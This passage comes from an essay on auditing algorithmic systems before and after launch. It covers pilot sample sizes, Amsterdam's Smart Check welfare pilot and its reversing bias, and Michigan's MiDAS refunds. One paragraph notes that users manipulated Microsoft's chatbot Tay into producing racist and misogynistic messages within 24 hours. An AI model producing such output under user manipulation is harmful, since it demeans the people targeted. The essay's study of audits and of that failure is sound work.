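A pilot is a small impact audit, so the same arithmetic applies. A pilot with 800 men and 800 women has about a 93% chance of detecting the 7.5-point gap, but only about a 39% chance of detecting a gap half that size. An employer whose pilot found no gap would still have to keep tracking outcomes for men and women after launching the tool.

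A regulator can also demand proof of safety before it approves a product. Raji and colleagues cite medical devices as a model. American law requires manufacturers to have procedures for ensuring that a device's design suits its intended use. Even with these checks before release, the companies still watch for problems after they start selling the device.

Approval also takes time, and the delay can cause harm if the existing process is worse than the tool. Suppose recruiters without the tool shortlist 30% of men and only 19.5% of women, a ratio of 0.65. For every week that the flawed tool waits for approval, 15 women miss a place on the shortlist that the tool would have given them. Nobody will know this unless the auditor has also measured the recruiters' shortlisting rates.

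### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam's 2023 pilot of Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, is a test of the argument for pilots. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on real applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents their account.

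The city took far more care than Michigan had. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and consulted experts and a council that included welfare recipients. It defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations equally across groups, and measured its own caseworkers by the same standard.

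| What the city tested | Who was more likely to face a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Corrected model, before launch | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally likely |
| Corrected model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality. The city corrected this by changing how much weight different past cases had in training. In internal tests, the corrected model also looked 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

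Neither result held for new applicants. Over nearly 1,600 live applications, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' analysis found that the model was also more likely to flag parents wrongly, which the city had not checked.

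The reporters do not establish why the bias changed direction, and the city could not tell either. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, and chance may also have played a part, since 1,600 applications contain a limited number of wrongful flags. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

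The pilot worked well as a safeguard. Rotterdam used its fraud model for about four years, whereas Amsterdam gave up on Smart Check within nine months. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register had recorded in advance that the city would judge after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and the city did so. But Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of evidence of impact. The forecasts had looked good, and only results from real applicants contradicted them.

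Real applicants also bore the risk. The council that included welfare recipients had asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights, and noted that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Bias remained after the city stopped the experiment, because it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be skewed against women and Dutch nationals.

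### Harms that appear only in use

Unlike Amsterdam, some developers don't know which harm to test for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) collects cases in which ordinary users found problems that the developers' tests had missed. One team spent many months reducing racial and gender bias in its image-captioning software, but after launch users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it, but users later found that it tended to keep white faces in the picture and crop out Black ones.

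Shen and colleagues give several reasons. People use systems in ways that developers did not expect, social norms change, and testers may lack the background to recognise a problem. Better testing before launch could catch some of these problems but not others. A more varied team, or a larger set of pictures, could have caught the mislabelled mosques. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, however, learned from its conversations on Twitter and was producing racist and misogynistic messages within 24 hours. Microsoft could have foreseen that strangers would try to corrupt it, but no version tested before launch would have contained what they later taught it.

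Systems that adapt to each user extend this problem. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that most audits send isolated prompts to a model with no memory, although such systems change as they learn about a person. Someone might at first enjoy restaurant suggestions based on their ethnic background and later find them demeaning, even though an auditor could not have marked any single answer as harmful. This is a position paper with no experiment. A long simulated conversation might reveal more than Cha allows, but no simulation can establish how a real person will feel about a system after using it for a year.

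Mökander and colleagues consider preventing harm one of the main reasons to audit AI. But they accept that nobody can guard in advance against every risk of a system with almost unlimited possible outputs, and they want audits of applications to continue after release.

Hiring tools also cause harms of this kind, which an audit cannot find by testing a tool on last year's applications. Once applicants hear that a tool marks down career breaks, some will disguise theirs as freelance work and others will stop applying. Those who report their breaks honestly may then do even worse by comparison.

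### What a late finding is worth

A late finding can still help the people already harmed. In Michigan, the agency's full review led to $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that a separate lawsuit ended in 2017 with safeguards to ensure that people heard about accusations and had time to respond. Five years later, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, which went to about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

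For many of them this was poor compensation. Carr describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt or were still failing credit checks years afterwards. Missed interviews are also hard to make up for. If the hiring tool's auditor reports after a week, the employer can look again at the 40 women's applications while the jobs are still open, but after a year most of those jobs will have been filled.

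Late findings about one system may do more good by improving other systems. Amsterdam's officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents claiming childcare benefits. The scandal involved nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents and led the government to resign in 2021. A policy adviser on the Amsterdam project said the city had learned from what happened before. The city's bias tests, its pilot and its willingness to stop are consistent with that account, but one city's experience is weak evidence that late findings generally deter harm elsewhere.

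A penalty deters best when it comes while the people responsible are still in their posts. Michigan's governor began replacing the agency's leadership only in 2021, eight years after MiDAS started. An employer that expects an auditor to read its shortlists every week has a much stronger reason to test the tool on last year's applications before using it.
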